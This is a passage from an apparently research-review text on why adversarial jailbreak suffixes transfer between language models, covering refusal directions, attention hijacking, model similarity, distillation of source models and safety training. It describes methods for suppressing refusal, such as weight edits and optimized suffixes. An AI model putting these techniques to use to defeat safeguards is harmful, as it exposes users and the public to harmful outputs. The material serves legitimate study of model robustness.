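A suffix transfers only if it stops a second model from refusing, although the search for the suffix never measured its effect on that model. Researchers can observe this effect in an open-weight model by reading its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

### The refusal direction

A language model works in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of these activations that controls refusal. They ran 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The refusal direction *r* is the difference between the two average activations:

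*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *a*(harmful request) − (1/*m*) Σ *a*(harmless request)

Here *a* is the activation, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of requests. Arditi and colleagues read the activations at the chat-format markers after the user's message, because by then the model has processed the whole request. Each combination of layer and marker gave one candidate, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

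Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then *r* is (4, 0), because only the first number differs between the two averages.

To show that this direction causes refusal, the researchers changed the activations while the models ran. Removing the part along *r*, which would turn (5, 3) into (0, 3), made the models answer harmful requests. Adding *r*, which would turn (1, 2) into (5, 2), made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

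Editing the weights of Qwen 7B to remove the direction permanently raised its compliance with harmful HarmBench requests from 7.0% to 79.2%. With GCG suffixes optimized separately for each request, compliance was 79.5%. The same weight edit raised Llama-2-7B's compliance from zero to only 22.6% when the model had its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. Without that prompt, the edited model's compliance was 79.9%.

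Describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on the model's lack of an ability, and finds a different direction for each, though adding any of them has much the same effect on how often a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same method to two models newer than the original 13, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

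Arditi and colleagues then tested how a suffix affects activations along this direction in Qwen 1.8B. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests alone, with an optimized suffix, and with random text of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along *r* for the plain requests and for those with random text. With the optimized suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The experiment used one small model and one suffix, so it could not explain why some suffixes work more widely than others.

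### Which suffixes transfer

Ball and colleagues studied that question with far more suffixes. They released their study in October 2025 and later published a revised version in a journal, *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026). They ran GCG with 100 random seeds for each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. (The first version had only one suffix per request for Vicuna and Llama 2.) A large Llama 3 model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its labels agreed with 98.65% of them.

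They defined *a* as the activation for a request alone, *a*′ as the activation for the same request with a suffix, and *u* as the refusal direction scaled to length 1.

- **Refusal connectivity**, *a* · *u*, is how strongly the request activates refusal before anyone adds a suffix.
- **Suffix push**, *a* · *u* − *a*′ · *u*, is how far the suffix moves the activation against the refusal direction.
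- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. It is the length of *a*′ − *a* after removing the part along *u*.

In the two-number example, *u* is (1, 0). If a request has the activation (5, 3) and a suffix changes it to (2, 7), the refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4. (Ball and colleagues use *r* instead of *u* in the first two formulas. This only multiplies the results by a constant, which drops out when they put all three quantities on a common scale.)

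They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. The table gives the coefficients from the revised version. The last column is the share of the variation in success that the three quantities and their interactions explain.

| Source → target | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Explained |
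|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, new requests | −1.29 | +3.05 | +0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna, new requests | −4.85 | +3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2, new requests | −1.38 | +3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2, new requests | −0.18 (n.s.) | +1.06 | +0.53 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen2.5 | −1.26 | +1.34 | +0.53 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 → Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (n.s.) | −0.99 (n.s.) | +1.59 (n.s.) | 4% |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

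Each coefficient is a change in the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On Qwen, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by *e*^3.05, or about 21, which would raise a suffix's chance of success from 1% to about 18%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplies the odds by 2.9, which would raise a 1% chance to about 3%.

Suffix push had a clear positive effect on jailbreak success in all four models. Requests that activated refusal strongly were harder to jailbreak, though on Llama 3.2 this effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The role of the orthogonal shift is doubtful. In the first version of the study, a larger shift went with more success on every model, but with fuller data for Vicuna and Llama 2, it went with less success on both.

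The strong effect of suffix push is less surprising than the coefficients make it seem, because Ball and colleagues measured it just before the model began its reply, along the direction already known to control refusal. A large push at that point is nearly the same thing as being about to comply. Suffix push doesn't explain why text optimized on Llama 3.2 should also move Qwen's activations toward compliance, which presumably depends on how similarly the two models represent requests. On Llama 3.2 itself, the three quantities left about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

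Similarity in meaning between two requests was a much weaker predictor than suffix push of whether a suffix optimized for one would work on the other. Ball and colleagues measured similarity with the model's own activations and with a separate program that compares sentences, and found small effects with both. When they added the activation-based measure to the main regression, its coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.62, compared with 1.03 to 3.62 for suffix push. A suffix therefore seems to act mostly on refusal regardless of topic.

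This may also explain why some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a related pattern. Suffixes with a final loss of 1.5 or more would normally count as failures, but they worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for suffixes with a lower loss. A search can keep making its chosen opening more likely without further weakening refusal. The overfitting that Zou and colleagues suspected in their four-model run could have the same cause.

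### Testing the account by intervention

Ball and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether more push causes more success, since a correlation alone can't show that. In the first, they had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and checked whether versions that activated refusal less were easier to jailbreak. They were, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

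In the second, they changed GCG's objective on Llama 3.2 to reward suffixes for pushing against the refusal direction, which is similar to what DSN and other refusal-suppressing attacks try to do. They tested 2,000 suffixes on each of 20 requests that the model refused without a suffix. The success rate rose from 1.4% with the ordinary objective to 2.1% with the best weighting of the new term. In a smaller test with 100 suffixes, rewarding orthogonal shift instead raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%. With the heaviest weightings, both changes made the attack worse than ordinary GCG.

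These results weakly support the account. The researchers tried six weightings for each change and compared the best one with the original, which favours the new objective. In the smaller test, successes rose from 29 to 53. Both experiments measured success on the model used for the search, so they don't show that extra push helps a suffix transfer to a different model.

### Better-defended source models

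Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes optimized on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues show this in a plot without giving rates, but they describe success from Qwen to Llama 3.2 as very low and attribute the lack of significant effects in the last row of the table to it.

One possible reason is that a search on a well-defended model can succeed only by finding a suffix with a strong push, which is more than enough for a less defended model. But the comparison changes both the source and the target. Qwen was also easier to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so it might have been the easier target regardless of the source. A fair test would try suffixes from several sources on the same targets. *Snare* (2026) comes closer, with three open-weight source models and a varied set of targets, and finds that suffixes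 from Llama-3-8B transferred best to models of other designs.

The 2023 results show that a suffix can transfer without a well-defended source model. Vicuna was one of the easiest models to jailbreak, yet a suffix optimized only on Vicuna models worked on about a third of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the strength of the source matters at all, other factors must matter too, such as Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies. Source strength could still have played a part in the later decline, because an attacker targeting a very well-defended closed model may have no open model of similar strength to search on.

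### How a suffix takes over attention

The refusal direction describes the model's state just before it replies. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced how a suffix produces that state. Information moves between tokens only through attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier ones, so the researchers could block individual routes and see which ones the attack depended on.

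Researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks of the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and blocked attention between the suffix and the markers after the user's message. Almost every attack then failed. Blocking attention between the suffix and other parts of the text, such as the opening words of the reply, stopped an attack only occasionally. The suffix did more than produce an affirmative opening. When the researchers wrote that opening into the reply themselves, blocking attention between the suffix and the markers still defeated more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

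They also did the reverse, pairing failed attacks with successful ones on the same request. They took what attention had delivered to the markers in the successful attack and copied it into the failed one. Most of the 300 failed attacks then succeeded.

To measure how much of this information comes from the suffix, they used a dominance score. What attention delivers to the last marker is a sum *Y* of contributions from all earlier tokens. If the suffix's tokens together contribute *S*, their dominance is

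(*S* · *Y*) / (*Y* · *Y*).

If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), then *Y* is (4, 0) and the suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so a higher score for the suffix means a lower combined score for the request and the rest of the prompt.

In the upper half of Gemma 2's layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. Across 350 suffixes, those with higher dominance in one of the later middle layers tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55. On a small Qwen2.5 model, the correlation was 0.62. The pattern persisted on Gemma 2 when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attacks that ended in refusal, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of success.

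Their interventions had larger effects than those of Ball and colleagues. Rewarding attention to the suffix during the search raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5. To make suffixes less effective, they weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the markers. On prompts chosen so that 60% succeeded, this cut the success rate to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. It lowered scores on tests of ordinary ability by at most about two percentage points. These results all concern transfer between requests on one model.

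### Whether the two accounts agree

The two accounts appear to describe different stages of one process. Arditi and colleagues had already seen both stages in Qwen 1.8B. They identified the eight attention heads, separate units within the attention layers, that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. When the suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

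The evidence for that link comes from a single suffix, and nobody has shown that it holds for the thousands in the later studies. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes, but not whether that contribution points against the refusal direction, and they leave the relation between the two accounts open. A suffix could in principle dominate attention while its contribution is mostly orthogonal to the refusal direction.

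*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a model can still answer a request that has lost its influence. The paper reports that, in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations at the end of the user's message mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the last marker mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. Leaving out the markers lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

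To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing the models' activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families.

GCG suffixes generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal, and it flagged 91% to 100% of the successful suffix attacks on the three models. So a suffix can switch off refusal while leaving the model with a usable representation of what the user asked for. This may also resolve a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues mention between their results and an earlier study, in which suffixes barely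 changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

### From open models to closed ones

The models in these suffix experiments had 1 to 13 billion parameters and public weights. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they warn that their findings may not extend to the leading closed models. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, so they can't calculate suffix push on GPT-4o or Claude. Any claim about what a suffix does inside those models is an inference from smaller ones.

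If the inference holds, it makes two of the explanations for the decline more precise. The first is that models have become less alike, so a suffix optimized on one no longer shifts another's activations away from its refusal direction, although a different suffix would. The second is that some models are robust, meaning the search can't find any suffix that shifts their activations far enough.

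## Similarity between source and target models

In 2023, a suffix optimized on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies, worked on about a third of requests to GPT-3.5. If the resulting similarity between the models helped the suffix transfer, later closed models may resist such suffixes only because they no longer resemble the open models that attackers use as sources. There is fairly good evidence that similarity between models helps attacks transfer. There is much less evidence that open and closed models have become less similar, and some of it suggests the opposite.

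### Sources trained on Claude's replies

Zou and colleagues proposed testing this conjecture with copies of Claude and GPT-4 as source models. They never ran the full test, but one of their plots comes close to it by comparing the average success rates of suffixes from different source models on a group of black-box models. Suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies had the highest average.

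This result supports the conjecture less than it seems to. If transfer depends on resemblance, training a source on Claude's replies should improve the attack on Claude in particular, but an average over several targets can't show whether it did. The suffixes may have worked better on every target. If so, the LLaMA models were better sources in general, for instance because imitating Claude made them refuse more firmly and forced the search to find stronger suffixes.

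The contrast between GPT-3.5 and other targets has lasted. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used an improved search on Vicuna-7B and reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with one suffix, while its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models stayed low. That fits the conjecture, but the results could look the same if GPT-3.5 were poorly defended against suffixes from any source model.

### Measuring how alike two models are

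*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, which can't be compared number by number, so the researchers compared which prompts produce similar activations in each model.

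They ran every model on 10,000 harmless instructions and read the activation at the end of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If a link runs from each prompt to each of its nearest neighbours, the similarity of two models is

(number of links found in both models) / (number of links found in at least one).

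Suppose there are only four prompts, about bread, cake, Paris and Rome, and each is linked to its nearest neighbour. In one model, bread and cake link to each other, and so do Paris and Rome. The other model has the same links, except that Paris links to bread. Three links appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours each, two unrelated sets of activations would score about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw scores above 0.5, and a score of 0.5 means that two models share about two-thirds of their neighbours.

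They tested the models on 10,329 adversarial inputs, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They collected ten replies to each input, and GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT instructions. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by its average score over the ten replies, and counted it as successful on the target model if at least one of the ten replies scored 0.5 or higher.

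For each pair of models, the researchers used AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. Highly similar pairs never had a low value. Less similar pairs varied widely, and some had high values, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for two models to share weaknesses.

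The researchers plotted 380 pairs of models, counting each pair once in each direction. Because they averaged the two directions, only 190 of the results are distinct. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and they concluded that it strengthens with scale. However, only six of the models are that large, and three of those are successive versions of Llama 70B.

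A high AUROC also doesn't mean that many jailbreaks transfer. If a target answered only ten of the 10,329 inputs, and those were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. The finding that similar models never showed weak transfer therefore concerns how predictable the successes were, and a similar pair could still have a low success rate.

Only two of the 33 strategies added GCG suffixes, accounting for 626 inputs, or about 6% of the total. The other strategies included role play, appeals to authority and encoded text. The GCG suffixes were fixed strings from earlier work rather than optimized on each source model. This part of the study shows that similar models tend to have the same weak points, but not how often a suffix optimized on one will work on another.

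### Making a source resemble its target

Similar models may also share training data and safety training, so a correlation can't show that similarity itself causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to increase similarity. They trained a source model to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and never used the target's answers to harmful ones. To keep the source from losing its safety training, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data.

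Distillation made the models more similar in three pairs from different families. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 when Qwen2.5-7B learned from Llama-3.1-8B and when Llama-3.2-3B learned from Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the rise came early in training. Distillation between two Llama models had almost no effect, probably because they were already about as similar as their sizes allow.

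After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the source scored higher on the target in all three pairs, whatever threshold the researchers used for "strong". They then ran GCG on each source model before and after distillation, optimizing a separate suffix for each request. The suffixes from the distilled sources transferred better in every comparison, though the researchers show the size of the gains only in plots.

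The added refusals could also explain better transfer. If they made the source harder to jailbreak, the jailbreaks that still counted as strong would be more potent and would do better on the target even if the models had become no more alike. The timing also does not fit similarity perfectly, because similarity levelled off early while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer. Training a source on the refusals alone, or on a third model's answers, would help to separate these effects.

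The results still favour the view that a target can seem safe from suffixes found on a dissimilar source but fail against suffixes from a source that imitates it. Angell and colleagues also argue that stronger safety training cannot fix this, so developers should rely on separate classifiers outside the model. Three pairs of open models are weak evidence for that claim. The experiment also doesn't show that distillation would work against a closed model with much better defences.

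Overall similarity between two models is not enough for suffixes to transfer. *Snare* describes TrapSuffix, a defence that adapts a model by training a small number of extra weights. Suffixes optimized on the original model failed on the adapted one, although the two presumably still handle ordinary prompts in much the same way. A developer can therefore stop transfer with a targeted change that might barely affect a general measure of similarity.

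Transfer can also depend on which model is the source, as Ball and colleagues found between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, even though the similarity of two models is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions in their main comparison, which removed such differences.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Image jailbreaks for vision-language models are a more extreme example of attacks that work on their source models and almost no others. A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors; a connector, which converts those vectors into a form that a language model can use; and the language model itself. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimized images to make more than 40 of these models answer harmful requests.

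Every jailbreak image worked on the model it was optimized for, usually within 500 steps, but hardly any worked on another model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Images optimized on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group, although adding source models had greatly improved transfer between ordinary image classifiers.

To find models similar enough for transfer, the researchers then tested four that had started out identical and differed only in how much extra training data their developers had used. An image optimized on one of them raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. Transfer also weakened as a model continued to train. An image optimized on a model after one pass through its training data produced a harmfulness score of only about 40% on the same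 model after three passes, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack.

Attacking eight close relatives of a target together brought scores close to the maximum, except for one model whose developers had trained the connector separately before training the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge having no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so they can't predict which models are similar enough for an attack to transfer.

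They suggested that an image may give the search too much freedom. There are at most about 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of the usual length, but around 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible images of the size they used. With so many possible images, a search can easily find a jailbreak that depends on the peculiarities of all eight source models and on nothing that other models share.

### Attacks on inputs and on representations

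In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation. They distinguish attacks on a model's input, such as a text suffix, from attacks on its representations, the numbers it computes from the input. Models trained on similar data may respond to inputs in similar ways but store information very differently.

They illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output. The first computes a representation φ(*x*) of the input *x* and outputs *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a fixed set of weights. The second stores the same information in different coordinates and adjusts its weights to compensate. Any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs. But if an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the representation, the output changes by *w* · δ in the first network and by *w* · *Q*δ in the second, where *Q* is the matrix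 that relates the two sets of coordinates.

For example, let *w* be (2, 0) and δ be (1, 0), so the attack raises the first network's output by 2. If the second network stores the two numbers in reverse order, its weights are (0, 2), and adding the same δ has no effect. When *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network, as a share of the original effect, is about

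√(2 / (π*H*)).

With 4,096 dimensions this is only about 1%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on language models by using soft prompts, which are embeddings that can take any value and are placed before a request. A soft prompt optimized on one model mostly failed on independently developed models with embeddings of the same size. It often worked, though, on variants the researchers made by fine-tuning one Llama model on different data. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for these variants and below 0.05 for the independent models. The attacks' results varied a lot from run to run even on the model they were optimized on, so the failures to transfer are less certain than the successes.

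Gupta and colleagues found that text suffixes sometimes transferred between models from the same collection in which image jailbreaks had failed. They ran GCG on pairs of these models and tested each suffix on 14 others without any image. A single suffix could work on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger when source and target shared a language model, while a shared vision encoder made little or no difference. They argue that an image behaves like an attack on representations because each connector converts it differently for the language model.

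A growing difference between models' activations need not by itself stop suffixes from transferring, because two models can have very different internal coordinates and still respond alike to the same text. The nearest-neighbour measure suits this comparison better than cosine similarity, because rotating all of a model's activations leaves the neighbours unchanged. But the proof assumes two networks with identical outputs, and no closed model responds exactly as Vicuna does. The distinction between internal coordinates and responses explains why text can transfer where images don't, but not why suffixes transferred so much less to Claude 2 than to GPT-3.5.

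### Whether models have grown apart

The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models trained on different data are converging on a shared representation of reality. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) links similarity to the quality of the models and to the data they have seen. On this view, newer models should resemble one another more than older ones did, and attacks should transfer between them more easily, which is the opposite of the observed decline.

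*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that models share some structure from the claim that the amount they share is growing, and defends only the first. Most studies of similarity compare models at a single point in time, so they can't show a trend.

Researchers also disagree about how much structure models share. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses CKA, a measure of how closely two sets of activations match in overall structure, to compare models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Trained models scored 0.612, while models with random weights scored 0.864, which means that much of the resemblance came from their common design and that training reduced it. The trained models converged mostly in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer. The study did not test refusal, but if refusal works like other decisions, models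 could represent a request's meaning similarly and still differ in what makes them refuse it.

The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) covers four models. When similarity was measured by CKA, the models' design predicted it better than their developer or data source did, but a nearest-neighbour measure did not distinguish between the designs.

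In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) measured how similarity between models changed over time. They compared replies instead of activations so that they could include closed models. They sent 10,000 questions from public benchmarks to 32 models from six families. A separate program turned each reply into a vector, and the distance between two models was the average distance between their replies to the same question. Models released later had a smaller average distance from models in other families. With three other programs for producing the vectors, the correlation between release date and distance was between −0.52 and −0.55.

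This is evidence against models generally becoming less similar, but it covers little of the period when transfer fell most. Only two of the 32 models, GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, came out before 2024. GPT-2, from 2019, is so unlike the rest that it may account for part of the trend. The oldest Claude model dates from May 2025, and Vicuna is not included. Because nearly all the models are recent, an older model is compared mostly with newer ones, so it would look dissimilar even if models from the same year had always been equally alike. Newer models also answer more benchmark questions correctly, and correct answers tend to resemble each other.

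Qiao and colleagues also prove that two well-trained models must behave alike under certain conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between their replies is at most

η + √(κ₁ε₁ / 2) + √(κ₂ε₂ / 2).

Here η is the difference between the replies that the two models were trained to give, ε is how far each model falls short of its training goal, and κ is the largest factor by which any prompt is more common in use than in that model's training. If ε is 0.01 and κ is 2, each model adds only 0.1 to the limit. If κ is 200, each adds 1, and the limit is uninformative. Gibberish suffixes are extremely rare in ordinary training data, so κ could be enormous for prompts that contain them. Two models that respond alike to normal questions may therefore still respond differently to a suffix.

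Even if new models are becoming more like one another, that would not make them resemble an old source model. Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023, and many later tests still used them. Closed models could have become less like these two and more like the open models of their own time. If so, a suffix from a recent open model should transfer better. The few results so far are hard to interpret. Suffixes from the more recent Qwen3-8B almost always failed on closed reasoning models, but it had also been hard to find suffixes that worked on Qwen3-8B itself. The suffixes that Luo and Han took from Vicuna and Llama 2 did far better on one small closed model of 2026 than on another, so the age of the source can't fully explain the results.

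The known differences between models do not settle the matter either. Closed models may use different tokenizers from the source models, but the 2023 suffixes worked on models with entirely different tokens. Training data also differ, though developers take much of it from the same internet. Safety training is the difference most likely to affect refusal, but the main similarity measures leave it out, because Angell and colleagues used harmless instructions and Qiao and colleagues used benchmark questions. Two models could score as nearly identical on both measures and still refuse in very different ways.

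## Safety training and resistance to direct optimization

When an attacker runs GCG directly on a model's weights, neither a list of blocked strings nor differences from other models will protect it. If the search still finds no working suffix, either the model is robust or the search is too weak. Outsiders can run this test only on open-weight models.

Developers teach models to refuse in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce example answers, including refusals. In preference optimization, they train it to favour the better of two answers to the same request. Common methods of preference optimization are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

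### Direct attacks on preference-optimized models

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) is the broadest comparison of the two. It is the journal version of the 2024 paper that repeated GCG on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Six of its 13 open models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had safety training by preference optimization. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, did not.

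As in their tests on closed models, the researchers optimized three suffixes for each set of source models and tested them on the same 25 AdvBench requests. They reported ΔASR, using Llama Guard to judge whether replies were harmful. Llama Guard does not check whether replies are useful. One suffix made Gemma-7B give its advice on shoplifting in the voice of Yoda.

Suffixes from the 2023 source models, Vicuna and Guanaco, worked on some of the seven models without preference optimization, such as MPT-7B-Chat. On all six preference-optimized models, the average ΔASR was close to zero. BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, also transferred poorly to these six models.

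Those failures could still be due to differences between the source and target models, so Meade and colleagues also ran GCG directly on the six models. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. Many suffixes also failed on the model used to find them. The three suffixes for Llama-2-13B had an average ΔASR of 4.0 points. Two produced no harmful answers after 24 hours of searching, so the third must have added about 3 successes in 25 requests. The searches in the study averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in 2023, so the failures are unlikely to be due to stopping too early.

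### Refusal without resistance

Direct optimization jailbroke models fine-tuned on example answers much faster, even when they refused plain requests almost as reliably. The table shows the effect of GCG after 100 steps alongside the average share of harmful answers on five sets of plain requests, which comes from the 2024 version of the paper by Meade and colleagues.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers, no suffix | ΔASR after 100 steps |
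|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | preference optimization | 0.0% | 0 |
| Starling-7B-β | preference optimization | 1.0% | 0 |
| DistilLlama2-7B | fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies | 0.2% | 40 or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | fine-tuning with 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% | 40 or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | fine-tuning on answers a model wrote under human guidelines | 4.8% | 40 or more |
| Vicuna-7B | fine-tuning on ChatGPT's replies | 12.0% | 40 or more |

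The most informative case is DistilLlama2, the base version of Llama-2-7B trained on the chat version's replies. It refused plain harmful requests about as well as the chat version, but did not inherit the chat version's resistance to optimized suffixes. Refusing plain harmful requests is therefore poor evidence that a model can withstand an optimized attack.

Suffixes for the fine-tuned models also worked well on requests that weren't used to find them. On four of these models, they did better on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25, and they worked on requests for hate speech.

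It is less clear that preference optimization itself makes models more resistant, because the models in the table also differ in data, developer and amount of testing. To isolate the effect of the training method, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one by fine-tuning and one by DPO. In this comparison, their only controlled one, GCG broke both models equally fast and about equally often. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for DPO to work properly.

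The HarmBench tests by Mazeika and colleagues include more exceptions. Zephyr 7B, whose developers used DPO to improve helpfulness but not safety, answered 83.0% of the standard requests without an attack and 90.5% with GCG. Preference optimization can teach refusal only if the preferred answers are refusals. A Starling model, trained by RLHF to be both helpful and harmless, answered 65.0% without an attack and 89.0% with one. GPT-3.5 also had preference training, and it was the easiest closed model to attack in 2023.

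The system prompt may explain part of the disagreement over Starling. Meade and colleagues gave Starling the Llama 2 system prompt, which tells the model not to produce harmful, unethical or illegal content. They gave OpenChat the same prompt, and it resisted transferred suffixes despite having no preference-based safety training. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign also had it and were jailbroken within 100 optimization steps, while the Gemma models resisted transferred suffixes without any system prompt.

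### The 84% result on Llama 2

These failures are hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiment, in which a single suffix optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 88% of the requests used to optimize it and 84% of new ones. Later figures for the same model vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG success rates on AdvBench of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. In HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 34.5% of standard requests when each had its own suffix and on 20.0% when many requests shared one.

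The choice of judge could account for a large part of the gap. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced a phrase list with stricter judges, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 34% to 18% or 4%, depending on the judge. The same proportional drop would reduce 84% to about 44% or 10%. The real correction is probably smaller, because people checked the doubtful replies in 2023.

Results also depend on which requests are tested. AdvBench is so repetitive that 25 of its original requests contain the word "bomb", and a suffix that works on one of those will probably work on the others. Meade and colleagues drew their 25 requests from a subset chosen for variety.

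Chance may matter just as much. The 84% comes from one suffix, and the three suffixes for Llama-2-13B show how much separate runs can differ. A lucky run in 2023 and a few unlucky ones later could produce a large gap even if the method were the same. The system prompt is another possible cause. Meade and colleagues used the one with safety instructions, while the 2023 paper mentions only a default conversation template.

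Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 transfer test with the original kind of requests, 500 steps and a phrase list. They got similar results on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT, but the suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco never worked on Llama-2-7B. They attribute their disagreement with the earlier paper about transfer to having tested a wider range of models. This check did not cover direct optimization on Llama 2, so it does not explain the 84%.

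Even if the 84% result was lucky, it shows that a strong suffix for Llama-2-7B exists. Other searches may miss it, but that makes the model hard to attack, not immune.

### When a failed search misleads

Research on image classifiers had already shown that a failed attack can give false reassurance. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences that seemed to stop gradient-based attacks. Many relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, for instance by adding a step through which no meaningful gradient can pass. Attackers could still find those examples by approximating the gradient or searching in another way.

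GCG could fail for a similar reason. If safety training makes a model's gradients less informative, the search will test worse swaps even if good suffixes exist. Meade and colleagues did not test for gradient masking, and they say they are not claiming that these models have no transferable suffixes.

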